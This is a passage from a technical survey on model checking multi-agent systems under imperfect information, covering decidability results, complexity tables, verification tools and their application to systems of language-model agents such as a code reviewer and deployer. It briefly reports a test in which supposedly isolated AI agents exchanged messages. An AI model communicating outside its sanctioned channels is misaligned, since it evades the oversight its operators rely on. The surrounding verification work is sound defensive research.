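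If the players for the "there is" runs have winning policies, the formula is true, but it can also be true when they don't. For example, the formula "for every run π₁ there is a run π₂ whose first signal equals the second signal of π₁" is true in a system that can send any signals, but the player for π₂ has to choose its first signal before it can see the second signal of π₁. Adding variables that predict the future of another run can help in such cases. The method always finds the answer for formulas where all the "there is" quantifiers come first. It can also settle formulas where all the "for every" quantifiers come first, by checking their negation.

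### Why public actions help

Hierarchical information loses its advantage under the informed semantics, but public actions keep theirs. The proof in *Reasoning About Agents That May Know Other Agents’ Strategies* rests on two observations:

- Since the transitions are deterministic, the initial position and the sequence of joint actions determine the whole history.
- Since everybody sees all actions, two histories can look the same to an agent only if they have the same sequence of joint actions.

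The proof therefore uses a tree with one node for each sequence of joint actions. A node represents one history for each initial position, and all the histories that an agent might confuse with one another are at the same node. In the reviewer and deployer example, there are two initial positions, so every node represents two histories. Suppose the deployer knows that the reviewer objects exactly to bad builds:

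| Reviewer's action so far | Positions at this node | Positions that the informed deployer considers possible |
|---|---|---|
| None | good/new, bad/new | both |
| Stayed silent | good/silent, bad/silent | good/silent |
| Objected | good/objected, bad/objected | bad/objected |

A label at each node gives the action each policy prescribes for every initial position. At the root, the reviewer's label is "silent if good, object if bad", which is one of 2² = 4 possible labels. Another label for each agent records which initial positions that agent still cannot tell apart. After every action, two initial positions remain indistinguishable to an agent only if the agent could not tell them apart before, the new positions look the same to it, and the agents whose policies it knows would have taken the observed action in both cases.

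The last condition caused trouble under hierarchical information, where it involved labels on different branches. Here the algorithm finds all the labels it needs at a single node, so it can translate the whole problem into ordinary quantified CTL\*, without restrictions on what agents observe. Model checking that logic is decidable. The result holds for every choice of whose policies each agent knows, but the paper gives no bound on the complexity.

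Francesco Belardinelli, Alessio Lomuscio, Aniello Murano and Sasha Rubin had already proved decidability for systems with public actions under the uninformed semantics, first for ATL with knowledge in 2017 and then for Strategy Logic with knowledge in 2020. The 2021 proof builds on their translation. In 2005, van der Meyden and Wilke showed that distributed synthesis under the informed semantics is decidable on *broadcast systems*, which are very similar to systems with public actions.

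Public actions are a strong assumption because all hidden facts must be settled at the start. The number of histories that an agent cannot tell apart therefore never exceeds the number of initial positions. This fits card games in which the deck's order is fixed before the first move, but not a deployer that receives a new build every day, indefinitely, whose quality only the reviewer can see. Choosing the quality of each build would be an action that the deployer does not observe.

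### Coalitions that get the same news

In many systems, only some of the communication has to be public. Belardinelli and colleagues study systems in which agents can share data privately, and prove that model checking is decidable if outsiders never tell one member of a coalition something that they don't tell the others. They call a system *A-cast* for a coalition A if the following holds for any two positions s₁ and s₂ and any joint actions α₁ and α₂ that are possible there. Suppose that

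- no member of A can tell s₁ and s₂ apart,
- each member of A does the same in α₁ as in α₂, and
- at least one member of A cannot tell the two resulting positions apart.

Then no member of A can tell the two resulting positions apart.

The two original writers violate this condition. The environment's first request can go to writer 1 alone or to both writers. Writer 1 cannot tell the results apart, but writer 2 can. If both writers saw all requests, the system would be A-cast for the two of them.

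The condition allows coalition members to start with different information, because it applies only to positions that no member can tell apart. Members can also send each other private messages or keep secrets from each other, because the condition compares only cases where all members act in the same way.

The problem is decidable because the algorithm doesn't need to store most of each history. Normally, a coalition's policy has to take into account what one member considers possible, what another member would consider possible in that case, and so on, and the set of histories reached this way may grow without limit. In an A-cast system, if two of these histories follow the coalition's policies and have the same initial position, they look the same to every member, so uniform policies must prescribe the same actions after both. The algorithm therefore has to store only the initial and current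 positions of each history. A model with ten positions has at most 100 such pairs.

This reduces the problem to a finite game between two players. Model checking ATL\* is then 2EXPTIME-complete, the same complexity as with full information. This logic can express only uninformed knowledge, meaning what agents know without seeing each other's policies.

Every coalition in the formula must meet the requirement. A single agent always meets it, but a smaller coalition may fail even if a larger one that contains it does not. For example, agents 1, 2 and 3 may form an A-cast coalition in which agent 3 can send private messages to agent 1. In a formula about agents 1 and 2 alone, agent 3 is an outsider that can inform agent 1 without informing agent 2, so the smaller coalition fails the requirement.

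Belardinelli and colleagues also give a version of the condition that one can check on a program without constructing the game structure. In their modelling language, each agent owns variables and can make them visible or invisible to particular other agents. The condition holds if, whenever an agent outside the coalition acts, each of that agent's variables is either visible to all members of the coalition or hidden from all of them. Model checking then takes triply exponential time, because the game structure can be exponentially larger than the program.

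A-cast systems include systems with public actions and the broadcast systems of van der Meyden and Wilke. They don't include all hierarchical systems, in which a better-informed agent may learn things from the environment that a less-informed agent never learns.

The authors apply their result to *terrorist fraud*, an attack on protocols that let a person prove both their identity and that they are near a reader. The person is actually far away and helps an accomplice near the reader to pass the check once, but without enabling the accomplice to pass it alone later. Following their description, one can write the attack as

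⟨⟨person, accomplice⟩⟩ F (*accepted* ∧ ¬⟨⟨accomplice⟩⟩ F *accepted-without-help*)

In the protocol they analyse, the responses that would help the accomplice also reveal most of a session key. If the accomplice presents a nearly correct key, the reader supplies the rest, and the accomplice can impersonate the person from then on. This risk is meant to deter people from helping. The formula needs one coalition inside the scope of another, and they say existing decidable methods for agents with perfect recall could not handle this for the protocol. Their model of the protocol is simplified, and they have not yet implemented the algorithm.

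### The results side by side

All the results in this table assume perfect recall. "Temporal" means that the specification does not mention knowledge.

| What the agents observe | Specification | Decidable? | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | Temporal | No | – | Peterson and Reif; Pnueli and Rosner; for ATL, Dima and Țiplea |
| Hierarchical information | Temporal, with quantifiers in hierarchical order | Yes | Non-elementary | Berthon and colleagues |
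| Hierarchical information | Uninformed knowledge, in free formulas, with quantifiers in hierarchical order | Yes | Non-elementary | Maubert and Murano |
| Hierarchical information | Informed knowledge | No | – | Van der Meyden and Wilke; *Reasoning About Agents That May Know Other Agents’ Strategies* |
| Hierarchical information | Informed knowledge, without requirements of ignorance | Yes, for distributed synthesis | Not given | Van der Meyden and Wilke, as reported by Belardinelli and colleagues |
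| Public actions | Uninformed knowledge | Yes | 2EXPTIME-complete for ATL\* | Belardinelli, Lomuscio, Murano and Rubin; for the cost, Belardinelli and colleagues |
| Public actions | Informed knowledge, or any choice of whose policies each agent knows | Yes | Not given | *Reasoning About Agents That May Know Other Agents’ Strategies* |
| A-cast for every coalition in the formula | ATL\*, with uninformed knowledge | Yes | 2EXPTIME-complete; at most 3EXPTIME when starting from a program | Belardinelli and colleagues |

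## Agents without memory: complexity and working tools

An agent without memory chooses each action from its current observation alone. Its policy is a table with one row for each observation, so an agent with m observations and c actions has at most cᵐ policies. That number can be huge, but it is finite, so a model checker can in principle try every policy profile and check the closed system that each one produces. The problems that are undecidable for agents with perfect recall are therefore decidable for agents without memory, under both the informed and uninformed semantics. This holds only if agents' knowledge also depends on the current observation alone, because formulas that combine "until" with common knowledge are undecidable when agents reason from everything they have observed.

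### What a forgetful agent cannot do

Suppose two servers each hold half of a secret key. From a console, an intruder can query either server, and after each query it returns to the console. The intruder always sees its position and wants both halves:

F *half-1* ∧ F *half-2*

A memoryless intruder takes the same action every time it is at the console, so it always queries the same server. With one bit of memory, it could alternate between the servers and get the whole key.

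A check that considers only memoryless policies can therefore approve an unsafe system. In Strategy Logic, the claim that no policy gives the intruder the key is

∀y (intruder, y) ¬(F *half-1* ∧ F *half-2*)

and it is true if y ranges over memoryless policies. ATL works differently, as He, Mittelmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems*, point out. It requires only the members of the coalition to be memoryless and leaves all other agents free. The ATL\* formula ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ ¬(F *half-1* ∧ F *half-2*), with an empty coalition, covers every run of the model and is correctly false. He and colleagues define an extension of Strategy Logic that allows this too, because a formula can assign policies to some agents and leave the rest unrestricted.

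If a formula has one coalition operator in front of a temporal goal and is true for memoryless agents, it is also true for agents with perfect recall, since they can ignore what they remember. If it is false for memoryless agents, memory might make it true. A modeller can test this by adding memory to the model, for example a bit that records which server the intruder queried last. Each bit can double the number of positions. Repeating the search with more bits each time will eventually find a successful policy if one with finite memory exists, but a failed search with five bits doesn't rule out a policy that uses six.

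### Guessing a policy and checking it

An algorithm can decide whether a coalition can achieve a goal by guessing the members' tables and then checking them. The tables are no larger than the model, and for the simple goals of plain ATL the check takes polynomial time. Problems solvable this way form the class *NP*. An ATL formula can contain several coalition operators, some inside others, so the algorithm may have to solve many NP problems and use the answers to set up the next ones. Model checking ATL for memoryless agents with limited observation is complete for Δ₂ᵖ, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with a subroutine for NP problems. With full information, the same problem takes only polynomial time.

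The problem is PSPACE-complete for ATL\*. Petr Čermák and colleagues proved the same for Strategy Logic with knowledge operators. This is far below the non-elementary complexity for perfect recall, because each quantifier only adds another table to guess, and polynomial memory is enough to work through them all.

Huang and van der Meyden also assume memoryless agents, but their logic makes the policies part of the system's state, which increases the number of states. The environment in their encryption example has 12 states, one for each combination of two secret values, two key values and three possible channel contents. The encryption agent sees the secret and the key, so it distinguishes four situations, and in each its policy can allow either of two actions or both. There are therefore 3⁴ = 81 uniform policies and up to 12 × 81 = 972 states once policies are included. The number of states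 grows exponentially with the size of the model, but a single state and its policies can still be stored in polynomial space.

The complexity of model checking depends on which operators a formula may contain. With quantifiers over states and all of CTL\*, it is EXPSPACE-complete, so it can require exponential memory. It is in PSPACE if one either drops the quantifiers or restricts CTL\* to *CTL*, in which every temporal operator must directly follow "on every branch" or "on some branch".

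Both ways of expressing known policies fall within these lower-complexity fragments. The formula for "agent i knows agent j's policy" has a quantifier but no temporal operators. The operator D_{i, σ(j)}, which expresses what agent i could deduce if it knew j's policy, needs no quantifiers and can therefore occur in any CTL\* formula. Checking LTL formulas is already PSPACE-complete, so reasoning about known policies does not raise the complexity class here.

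### When a short program describes a large model

These results measure a model's size by its positions and transitions, but users of a model checker usually describe the model with a program. A program with n yes-or-no variables can have 2ⁿ positions, so a one-page program with 30 variables can have more than a billion. Policies can grow too, since an agent that sees k of the variables needs a policy table with up to 2ᵏ rows. An algorithm that takes polynomial time in the number of positions can therefore take exponential time in the length of the program.

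He and colleagues work out how much harder the problems become, using three more complexity classes. *NEXP* is like NP, but both the guess and the check may take exponential time. *P^NEXP* contains the problems solvable in polynomial time with a subroutine for NEXP problems. *AEXP(poly)* allows exponential time and polynomially many alternations between guesses for a claim and guesses against it.

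| Logic, for memoryless agents with limited observation | Model listed in full | Model described by a short program |
|---|---|---|
| ATL for one step, from the actual position | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete |
| ATL for one step, from every position the coalition considers possible | between NP and Δ₂ᵖ | P^NEXP-complete |
| ATL | Δ₂ᵖ-complete | P^NEXP-complete |
| ATL\* | PSPACE-complete | P^NEXP-complete |
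| Strategy Logic with knowledge | PSPACE-complete | AEXP(poly)-complete |

Strategy Logic becomes this hard because a quantifier over policies can act as a quantifier over Boolean functions. If an agent sees k variables and has two actions, its policy maps k bits to one bit. He et al. use this to encode statements such as "there is a function f such that, for every function g, a condition holds for all inputs". In their model, some agents first choose the input bits. Each of the other agents represents a function, sees only that function's inputs and answers with one bit. The model then records whether the answers satisfy the condition. The formula needs quantifiers, bindings and "next", but not "until" or a knowledge operator, so removing knowledge from the logic would not make the problem easier.

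The first two rows of the table differ because their policies have to achieve different things. If a policy only has to work for one step from the actual position, the algorithm can consider only the action for that position. If it has to work from every position that some member of the coalition considers possible, as in the reviewer and deployer example, the algorithm has to find actions that suit many positions at once.

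The result for ATL corrects an earlier one. In 2015, Xiaowei Huang, Qingliang Chen and Kaile Su claimed that model checking ATL and ATL\* on short descriptions is NEXP-complete. He and colleagues found errors in both parts of the proof. The proof of NEXP-hardness used a one-step formula of the kind in the table's first row, for which model checking is only PSPACE-complete. The proof of membership in NEXP used an algorithm with alternating guesses, which NEXP does not allow. He and colleagues place both logics in P^NEXP instead, and acknowledge help from GPT-5.6 Sol with their own proofs.

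On short descriptions, then, checking ATL\* is in the same complexity class as checking ATL. This compares only the worst cases, and real specifications may still take longer to check in ATL\*. MCMAS, a widely used model checker for multi-agent systems, supports ATL but not ATL\* for agents with limited observation. He and colleagues suggest investigating whether their result could lead to an efficient extension of MCMAS to ATL\*.

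### What the tools assume

Researchers have built several model checkers for multi-agent systems to answer different questions. Many are *symbolic*, meaning they represent large sets of positions with compact formulas instead of listing each position.

| Tool | What it checks | Memory | What agents observe | Semantics of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCMAS-SLK | Strategy Logic with knowledge | none | their own observations | uninformed, with the policy profile held fixed |
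| MCK | temporal and knowledge formulas about given programs | the user chooses | their own observations | informed |
| STV | ATL | none | their own observations | no knowledge operator |
| VITAMIN, as a checker for simple policies | ATL with a limit on the size of policies | none | every proposition | no knowledge operator |
| ATL\*AS | ATL\* | perfect recall | everything | no knowledge operator |

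MCMAS-SLK extends MCMAS to Strategy Logic. In its logic, agent a knows φ (written K_a φ) if φ is true, under the same policy profile, at every reachable position that looks the same to a. A position is reachable if any permitted actions lead to it, not just those the profile prescribes. Earlier epistemic versions of Strategy Logic used the same mixed definition. The tool's results are therefore reliable as uninformed knowledge for facts about the current position, such as whether the build is good, but not for what agents will do next.

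MCK, which Peter Gammie and Ron van der Meyden introduced in 2004, takes a program for each agent as input, so it checks a closed system, which gives the informed semantics. The user can choose whether an agent's knowledge depends on its current observation, on that observation and the time, or on everything it has observed.

The formulas in the other three tools contain no knowledge operator, so the only relevant assumption is what a policy may depend on. STV searches for memoryless policies that respect limited observation, so it treats good/silent and bad/silent as the same situation for the deployer. ATL\*AS would let the deployer see the build.

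### Adding a known policy to the model

None of these tools has a setting for "the deployer knows the reviewer's policy", but a user can encode it in the model. The simplest way is to permit the reviewer only the actions its policy prescribes. If the reviewer must object to bad builds and stay silent about good ones, bad/silent becomes unreachable. MCMAS-SLK then makes K_deployer *good* true at good/silent, as the informed semantics requires. But with this encoding, every other agent knows the policy too. The reviewer also has no alternative actions, so the model is unsuitable for checking whether the reviewer would gain by deviating.

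A more flexible encoding stores the policy in the state, an idea taken from Huang and van der Meyden. The example has four reviewer policies, which two extra yes-or-no variables can represent. Their initial values select the policy the reviewer must follow, and the values never change. The deployer knows the policy if it observes the variables, and otherwise considers all four policies possible. The same model can include some agents that observe the variables and others that don't. Adding the variables increases the model from 10 positions to at most 40.

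In STV or MCMAS-SLK, this encoding changes what the deployer can do as well as what it knows. If the deployer observes the extra variables, it can ship on silence when the reviewer objects to bad builds and ship on objection when the reviewer objects to good ones. In ATL\*AS, the variables change nothing for the deployer, because it can already see the build. ATL\*AS also can't model an agent that is ignorant of the policy, because every agent sees everything.

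The drawback is size. A reviewer that sees ten variables and chooses between two actions needs 1,024 extra variables to represent all its policies, one for each row of the table. A user would include only a few plausible policies, and any claim about what an agent knows would then depend on which ones the user chose.

### Model sizes and running times

The best recent measurements are for agents with perfect recall and full observation. In *ATL\*AS*, Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli (2025) present what they describe as the first model checker for all of ATL\* and compare it with MCMAS-SL[1G], a relative of MCMAS-SLK for Strategy Logic formulas with one goal. In the test, several processes compete for a shared resource, and each must be able to ensure that it never waits forever.

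| Processes | Positions | ATL\*AS | MCMAS-SL[1G] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 0.94 s | 0.15 s |
| 3 | 21 | 1.63 s | 3.96 s |
| 4 | 49 | 3.17 s | 234.25 s |
| 5 | 113 | 6.85 s | 4,339 s |
| 6 | 257 | 21.40 s | 60,851 s (about 17 hours) |

With six processes, ATL\*AS is about 2,800 times faster. Both problems are 2EXPTIME-complete, so the gain comes from better algorithms for translating formulas and solving games, and from the simpler logic. The number of positions alone is a poor guide to running time, since a model with only 257 positions took the older tool most of a day.

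ATL\*AS can also check systems whose runs end after finitely many steps, and checking these is much faster. Its symbolic method took less than an hour and a half to check a counter with more than three million positions, while a version that lists all positions needed over 27 hours for fewer than 500,000. Long formulas were a bigger obstacle than large models. The tool failed on a model with about 1,000 positions when formulas required 19 or more events in sequence, because the programs that translate formulas into automata ran out of resources.

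In a more realistic test, an attacker tries to compromise five servers and two automated defenders share a budget for countermeasures. The tool handled versions with over a million positions in less than an hour. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli also searched for the smallest budget that guarantees that no server is still compromised after ten steps. That budget was 10, 12 or 14, depending on how the defenders turn evidence into suspicion.

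Real defenders would not see everything the attacker does, so the model permits some countermeasures only when a defender's evidence makes it suspicious enough. This limits which actions are available, but a policy in ATL\* can still choose among them based on the attacker's position, for example when deciding which server to monitor. The budgets are therefore lower bounds for defenders that have only the evidence. An exact answer would require uniform policies, and with perfect recall the problem would then be undecidable in general.

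### Limited observation as a comparison of runs

A single run cannot show whether a policy is uniform. If the deployer ships a good build after the reviewer stays silent, the run is consistent with both "ship on silence" and the impossible policy "ship good builds". Only a second run, with a bad build and the same silence, distinguishes them. Properties that compare several runs are called *hyperproperties*. They include many security requirements, such as the requirement that changing a secret input must not change what an outsider sees.

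In *Strategy Logic, Imperfect Information, and Hyperproperties*, Beutner and Finkbeiner (2025) connect two extensions of Strategy Logic. In the first, by Berthon and colleagues, each quantifier specifies what its policy may depend on. In the second, HyperSL, all policies have full information, but a formula can compare the runs of several policy profiles. They prove that problems in either logic can be translated into the other, provided that no formula about policies appears inside a temporal operator.

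The translation of limited observation into HyperSL first adds labels that identify every position and record each agent's last action. It then replaces "there is a policy x based on observation o" with "there is a policy x that passes the following test". In any two runs where the agent follows x and the other agents follow any policies, the agent must take the same action in both as long as the runs look the same under o. A policy that passes may still break this rule after histories that x prevents, but those histories never affect the result.

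This is the uninformed version of uniformity because it allows "any policies at all", and a small change makes it informed. Suppose one agent picks the build's quality, and the deployer knows the reviewer's policy r. The test should then compare only runs in which the reviewer follows r, though the quality may still differ between runs. Whether "ship good builds, hold bad ones" passes now depends on r. Beutner and Finkbeiner do not discuss this variant, but it matches the uniformity check in *Reasoning About Agents That May Know Other Agents’ Strategies*.

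The translation in the other direction places several copies of the game side by side, one for each run that the formula compares. Each agent has a counterpart in every copy, which sees only that copy. An additional formula ensures that counterparts with the same policy act alike whenever their copies have had the same history. A game with ten positions becomes one with 100 for two runs and 1,000 for three. Beutner and Finkbeiner suggest testing how existing tools for limited observation, such as MCMAS and STV, perform on the translated problems. Both logics assume perfect recall and are undecidable in general, so a tool limited to agents without memory would cover only part of the problem.

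### When several agents must share a policy

Strategy Logic can require several agents to follow the same policy by binding one variable to all of them. An example from Beutner and Finkbeiner is

∃x ∀y (1, x)(2, y)(3, y) G F *goal*

which means that agent 1 has a policy that reaches the goal again and again, whatever single policy agents 2 and 3 both follow. (The original also specifies what x and y may depend on.) They had already combined shared policies with hyperproperties in a 2024 paper, *On Alternating-Time Temporal Logic, Hyperproperties, and Strategy Sharing*.

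Requiring agents to share a policy can make a goal harder or easier to achieve. For example, two cops chasing a robber who goes left or right succeed by covering one direction each. If they must share a policy, they both go the same way and the robber can go the other. The restriction helps the robber, so a guarantee that holds against opponents that share a policy may fail once one of them gets a different policy.

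A shared policy also differs slightly from shared code. In these logics, a policy depends on the position or history of the whole system, so two agents with the same policy take the same action at the same moment. He and colleagues require the policy to be uniform for every agent that uses it, which means it cannot depend on anything that one of those agents cannot see. If one reviewer sees only the source code and another sees only the test results, their shared policy can depend on neither. Two copies of a program with the rule "object if what you see looks bad" could still react differently, because they receive different inputs.

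Modeling identical code requires comparing what the first reviewer does after certain inputs with what the second does after the same inputs, possibly in another run. This is again a hyperproperty. The formula Beutner and Finkbeiner use to make counterparts act alike could be a starting point, with "the same inputs" replacing "the same history".

### Letting a language model propose policies

For memoryless agents, finding a successful policy is usually much harder than checking one. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics*, Aruta, Malvone and colleagues (2026) therefore use a language model to propose policies and VITAMIN, an open-source model checker, to verify them. The checker accepts a policy only if it works, so a bad proposal wastes time but cannot lead to a false guarantee.

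Existing tools look for policies that people could easily read. Each policy is an ordered list of rules, such as "if the reviewer has objected, hold; otherwise, ship", and the agent applies the first rule whose condition is true. The total size of the conditions must not exceed a limit k. The tools go through all candidate policies, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with k.

The language model, Qwen3-32B, receives a description of the game, the coalition, the goal and the limit, and returns a list of rules for each coalition member. If VITAMIN rejects the proposal, the model can try again after receiving an explanation of what went wrong. A separate ATL check determines whether the coalition could achieve the goal if policy size were unlimited. If not, no short policy can work either.

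Aruta and colleagues built a collection of 4,211 problems and report results for 1,411 of them. The system was right in 92% of these, counting both verified policies and correct refusals to propose one. In 41 cases the model proposed a policy that didn't work. In another 72 it failed to produce a valid policy although the ATL check had found the goal achievable. Some of these 72 may not be real errors, since the goal may require a policy larger than k. But the figures exclude 51 problems on which the model reached its output limit, and counting those as failures would reduce the accuracy to about 89%.

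The system took about 200 seconds on a game with 50 positions, a coalition of 11 agents and a limit of 100. An exhaustive tool, NatSTV, took 312.5 seconds with 12 positions, three agents and a limit of 10, and ran out of time with 14 positions. Aruta and colleagues conclude that their method scales much better, but NatSTV can establish that no policy within the limit works, while the new system can do this only if the ATL check rules out policies of every size. A high limit also gives NatSTV more candidates to try, but makes the language model's search easier because more answers are acceptable.

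The guarantee also depends on which propositions the rules can use. In these experiments, a condition can use any proposition in the model, even one the agent cannot observe. For the reviewer and deployer, the checker would accept "if the build is good, ship; otherwise, hold", which the deployer cannot follow because it cannot observe whether the build is good. To rule this out, each agent's conditions would have to use only propositions it can observe, such as *objected* and *silent* for the deployer.

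## Applying the results to systems of AI agents

All the results so far assume an already written finite model. A company might build the reviewer and the deployer from language models that can call tools. A build would then be a repository of code, and an objection would be a message. The results would apply to this system only through a model of it, and a model checker cannot check whether that model is accurate.

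### From a deployment to a model

Someone who wants to verify the system has to supply four things:

1. a finite model of the environment, with the facts that matter as propositions
2. an abstraction of each agent's policy, or at least a list of the actions it can take
3. an observation relation for each agent
4. a statement of which agents know whose policies.

The environment model needs facts that are clearly true or false, so "good" might become "passes the acceptance tests". It must also account for delays. In a concurrent game structure, agents act on the current position, but a language model may take minutes to answer, and the position can change in the meantime. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, describes an agent that reads a trip date of 14 June from shared memory and starts drafting a flight booking. The user changes the date to 21 June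 during the drafting, and the agent books the old date even though no component has failed.

Khan's model splits each operation into reading, generating and writing. With this split, a model checker found examples of four kinds of timing error in systems of two agents with at most two memory cells and four operations. Modeling "read the review and ship" as a single step would leave out the case where the reviewer objects while the deployer is already preparing to ship.

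The simplest abstraction of a language model lets it take any available action at any time. If no bad build ships when the agents are modeled this way, none ships in the real system either, as long as the model includes everything they can do. An agent that knows a present fact in the model also knows it in the real system, because it has fewer histories to rule out there. Secrecy does not carry over, since an eavesdropper's ignorance in the model may depend on histories that the real agents would never produce. The abstraction also cannot prove that a good build will ever ship, because it allows the deployer to hold every build.

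The observation relations have to cover every channel between the agents, including shared files and logs that nobody intended as channels. An observation relation is an assumption that can be wrong. For example, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages in a July test.

Finally, someone has to translate the requirements into formulas. If a formula is wrong, a model checker can work correctly and still approve an unsafe system. Language models are unreliable at this kind of translation. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on specifying and verifying language-model agents, cites a test in which GPT-4o, by now an old model, translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. Its output was grammatical in 96.1% of cases but had the right meaning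 in only 24.8%.

### How fast the model grows

Each agent's local state records what the agent currently sees and remembers. A system of ten agents with 100 local states each has 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ joint states, before counting the environment's states.

| Agents with 100 local states each | Joint states | Time to list them at a billion per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁴ | 10 microseconds |
| 3 | 10⁶ | 1 millisecond |
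| 5 | 10¹⁰ | 10 seconds |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | about 3,200 years |

Some of these joint states may be unreachable, and symbolic tools do not have to list the states one by one. Still, the largest model that ATL\*AS handled in the tests described earlier had a few million positions, roughly as many as three such agents produce.

If the ten agents are interchangeable copies, it is enough to record how many are in each local state. That leaves about 4.3 × 10¹³ combinations, which a computer could list in 12 hours at the same speed. But the copies must be interchangeable in every respect that matters, including their roles, observations and how the specification treats them. For example, a reviewer and a deployer are not interchangeable, even if both run on the same language model.

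One hundred local states is also very few. An agent that remembers seven yes-or-no facts already has 128. Dantas and colleagues put a language model's vocabulary at about 100,000 tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes), so a four-token message has 10²⁰ possible contents. A usable model of the system must therefore leave out nearly everything the agents read and write, and keep only distinctions such as "objected" and "stayed silent".

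### Who knows whose policy

The remaining item on the list, who knows whose policy, depends on how the company obtained its agents.

| Arrangement | What one agent may know about another | What to assume in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | How the other responds to a given input | A known policy only if the agent also knows the other's prompt and tools, and that it is a copy |
| Published system prompt | The other agent's instructions | An unknown policy, unless something enforces the instructions |
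| Shared weights | The network that chooses the other's outputs | Depends on the specification |
| Outside vendor's opaque agent | Its past messages | An unknown policy |

Two copies of the same network behave differently when they have different prompts. If we treat the prompt as part of the policy, the copies follow different policies. If we treat it as the first thing an agent observes, they share one policy but have seen different things. In that case, a copy that knows its own policy also knows the other's, but it still has to find out the other's prompt. Under either description, a copy can't predict the other from the shared network alone.

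A published prompt does not determine a policy either, because different models follow the same instructions differently. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Under this rule, no bid does better than the bidder's true valuation. With each of two models, the agent with the highest valuation, 90, won all 30 trials. Llama 4 Scout bid 90 every time, while Llama 3.1 8B did so only once, with bids ranging from 75 to 100. A reader who knew the instructions and auction theory would therefore have correctly predicted Llama 4 Scout's bids but not most of Llama 3.1 8B's.

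For an outside vendor's agent, a cautious check considers every policy the agent could follow, as in the black-box semantics. This is often too pessimistic to prove anything useful. The company can narrow the range by limiting which messages and tool calls its own software accepts from the agent. Those limits are part of the game structure, so the company can rely on them without knowing the agent's policy.

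### Whether weights reveal a policy

Suppose the reviewer's developer publishes the reviewer's weights, the numbers that define its neural network. Does a deployer with these weights know the reviewer's policy?

A deployer who has the reviewer's weights arguably knows its policy. Combined with the prompt, the surrounding code and the method for selecting outputs, the weights determine an action after every history, as a policy must. The deployer can run the network on any history, including ones that never occur, so it can learn things it could never learn by watching the reviewer. In a small model, this is all the informed semantics requires. After the reviewer stays silent, the deployer has one alternative history to rule out, and it can run the reviewer on the bad build to see whether the reviewer objects.

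However, a real deployer has more than one bad build to check. A 100-byte file has 2⁸⁰⁰ possible contents, and each run of the network settles only one case. Having the weights gives the deployer all the information it needs, but not the ability to work out everything that follows from them. Under the informed semantics, the deployer already knows every consequence of the policy, an assumption philosophers call *logical omniscience*. By the same standard, anyone who knows the rules of chess knows whether White can force a win.

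Whether we should assume that an agent knows a policy depends on what the specification requires. If an agent must not discover a secret, we should assume that it knows the policy behind any weights it has, because it may happen to find the one consequence that reveals the secret. If an agent must know a fact before acting, we should assume that it does not know the policy until someone shows how it could work out that fact. Both choices are cautious, since knowing a policy can only add to what an agent knows about the past and present. A single formula can combine them, because Huang and van der Meyden's operator adds a known policy for one agent at a time. But when knowledge claims are nested, as in "the reviewer knows that the deployer does not know", there may be no choice that is cautious for the whole formula.

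### Proofs about neural networks

A proof about the network can cover more inputs than an agent could test, even infinitely many. Dantas and colleagues' example of industrial success is ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues used a tool called Reluplex to prove properties of these networks. One property is that, for ranges of distances and speeds, a network never outputs "no action needed" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

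Each ACAS Xu network has five inputs, 300 hidden neurons and about 13,000 parameters. Llama 3.1 8B, the smaller model in the auction, has eight billion parameters, about 600,000 times as many. This difference in size makes proofs harder, and so does the need to state exactly which inputs they cover. "Straight ahead and approaching" is a simple condition on five numbers, but nobody can write "this code is bad" as a condition on the tokens that a reviewer reads. The ACAS Xu proofs also concern only one decision by one network. In a multi-agent system, one network's output becomes another's input, and a proof has to follow this exchange over many steps.

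Dantas and colleagues estimate that the verification of language-model agents is three to four years behind that of neural networks. This estimate seems too optimistic, because most of the work they survey checks the software around the language model or the plans the model produces, and proves nothing about the model itself.

For example, the tool AgentProof extracts a graph of which agent or tool may run after which, and checks it against rules such as "a person must approve this step". It takes less than a second on graphs with up to 5,000 nodes. Of the 18 workflows its developers tested, 27% had structural defects and 55% failed a rule requiring human approval. The check doesn't depend on what the language model does at each node, but it requires a graph that is fixed in advance, and many agents decide their next step as they go. Dantas and colleagues find that tools that check the plans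 themselves can handle about 5 to 30 actions, while a long programming task can take more than 100.

### Policies that involve chance

Most results on Strategy Logic assume deterministic policies, but language models usually choose each token at random from a probability distribution. Random choice nearly removes the difference between the two semantics. Under the informed semantics, an agent rules out histories that are impossible under a policy it knows. If the reviewer stays silent on even one bad build in a million, silence doesn't rule out a bad build, so K_deployer *good* is false after every silence, even if the deployer knows the policy perfectly. A language model gives every token some probability above zero unless its software excludes the unlikely ones, so knowing its policy may rule out no histories.

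Probabilities describe what the deployer learns much better than the ordinary knowledge operator does. Suppose 10% of builds are bad, and the reviewer stays silent on 95% of good builds and 1% of bad ones. After a silence, the probability that the build is bad falls from 10% to 0.1 × 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.95), or about 0.12%. The deployer needs the reviewer's error rates to calculate this, so knowledge of the policy still matters, but the operator cannot express how much it matters.

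Some logics do allow random choices. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight* (Kurpiewski, Michalczyk and colleagues, 2025) applies a probabilistic version of ATL to a rocket that carries scientific experiments. The logic can express, for example, that a coalition can keep the rocket on a safe course with a probability of at least 99%, whatever the other agents do. Uniformity then requires a memoryless policy to assign the same probabilities to actions at any two positions that look the same to the agent. The logic has no knowledge operator, though, so it can't express that the deployer is 99% sure of something.

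Khan instead assumes that a language model always gives the same output for the same input. Some production systems enforce this by recording each output and replaying it after a crash. Khan admits that the results depend heavily on this assumption, and that outputs can vary even when the software always selects the most likely token. Replay doesn't let the deployer infer anything from the reviewer's silence, because the reviewer's original output was random.

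### Policies that change with an update

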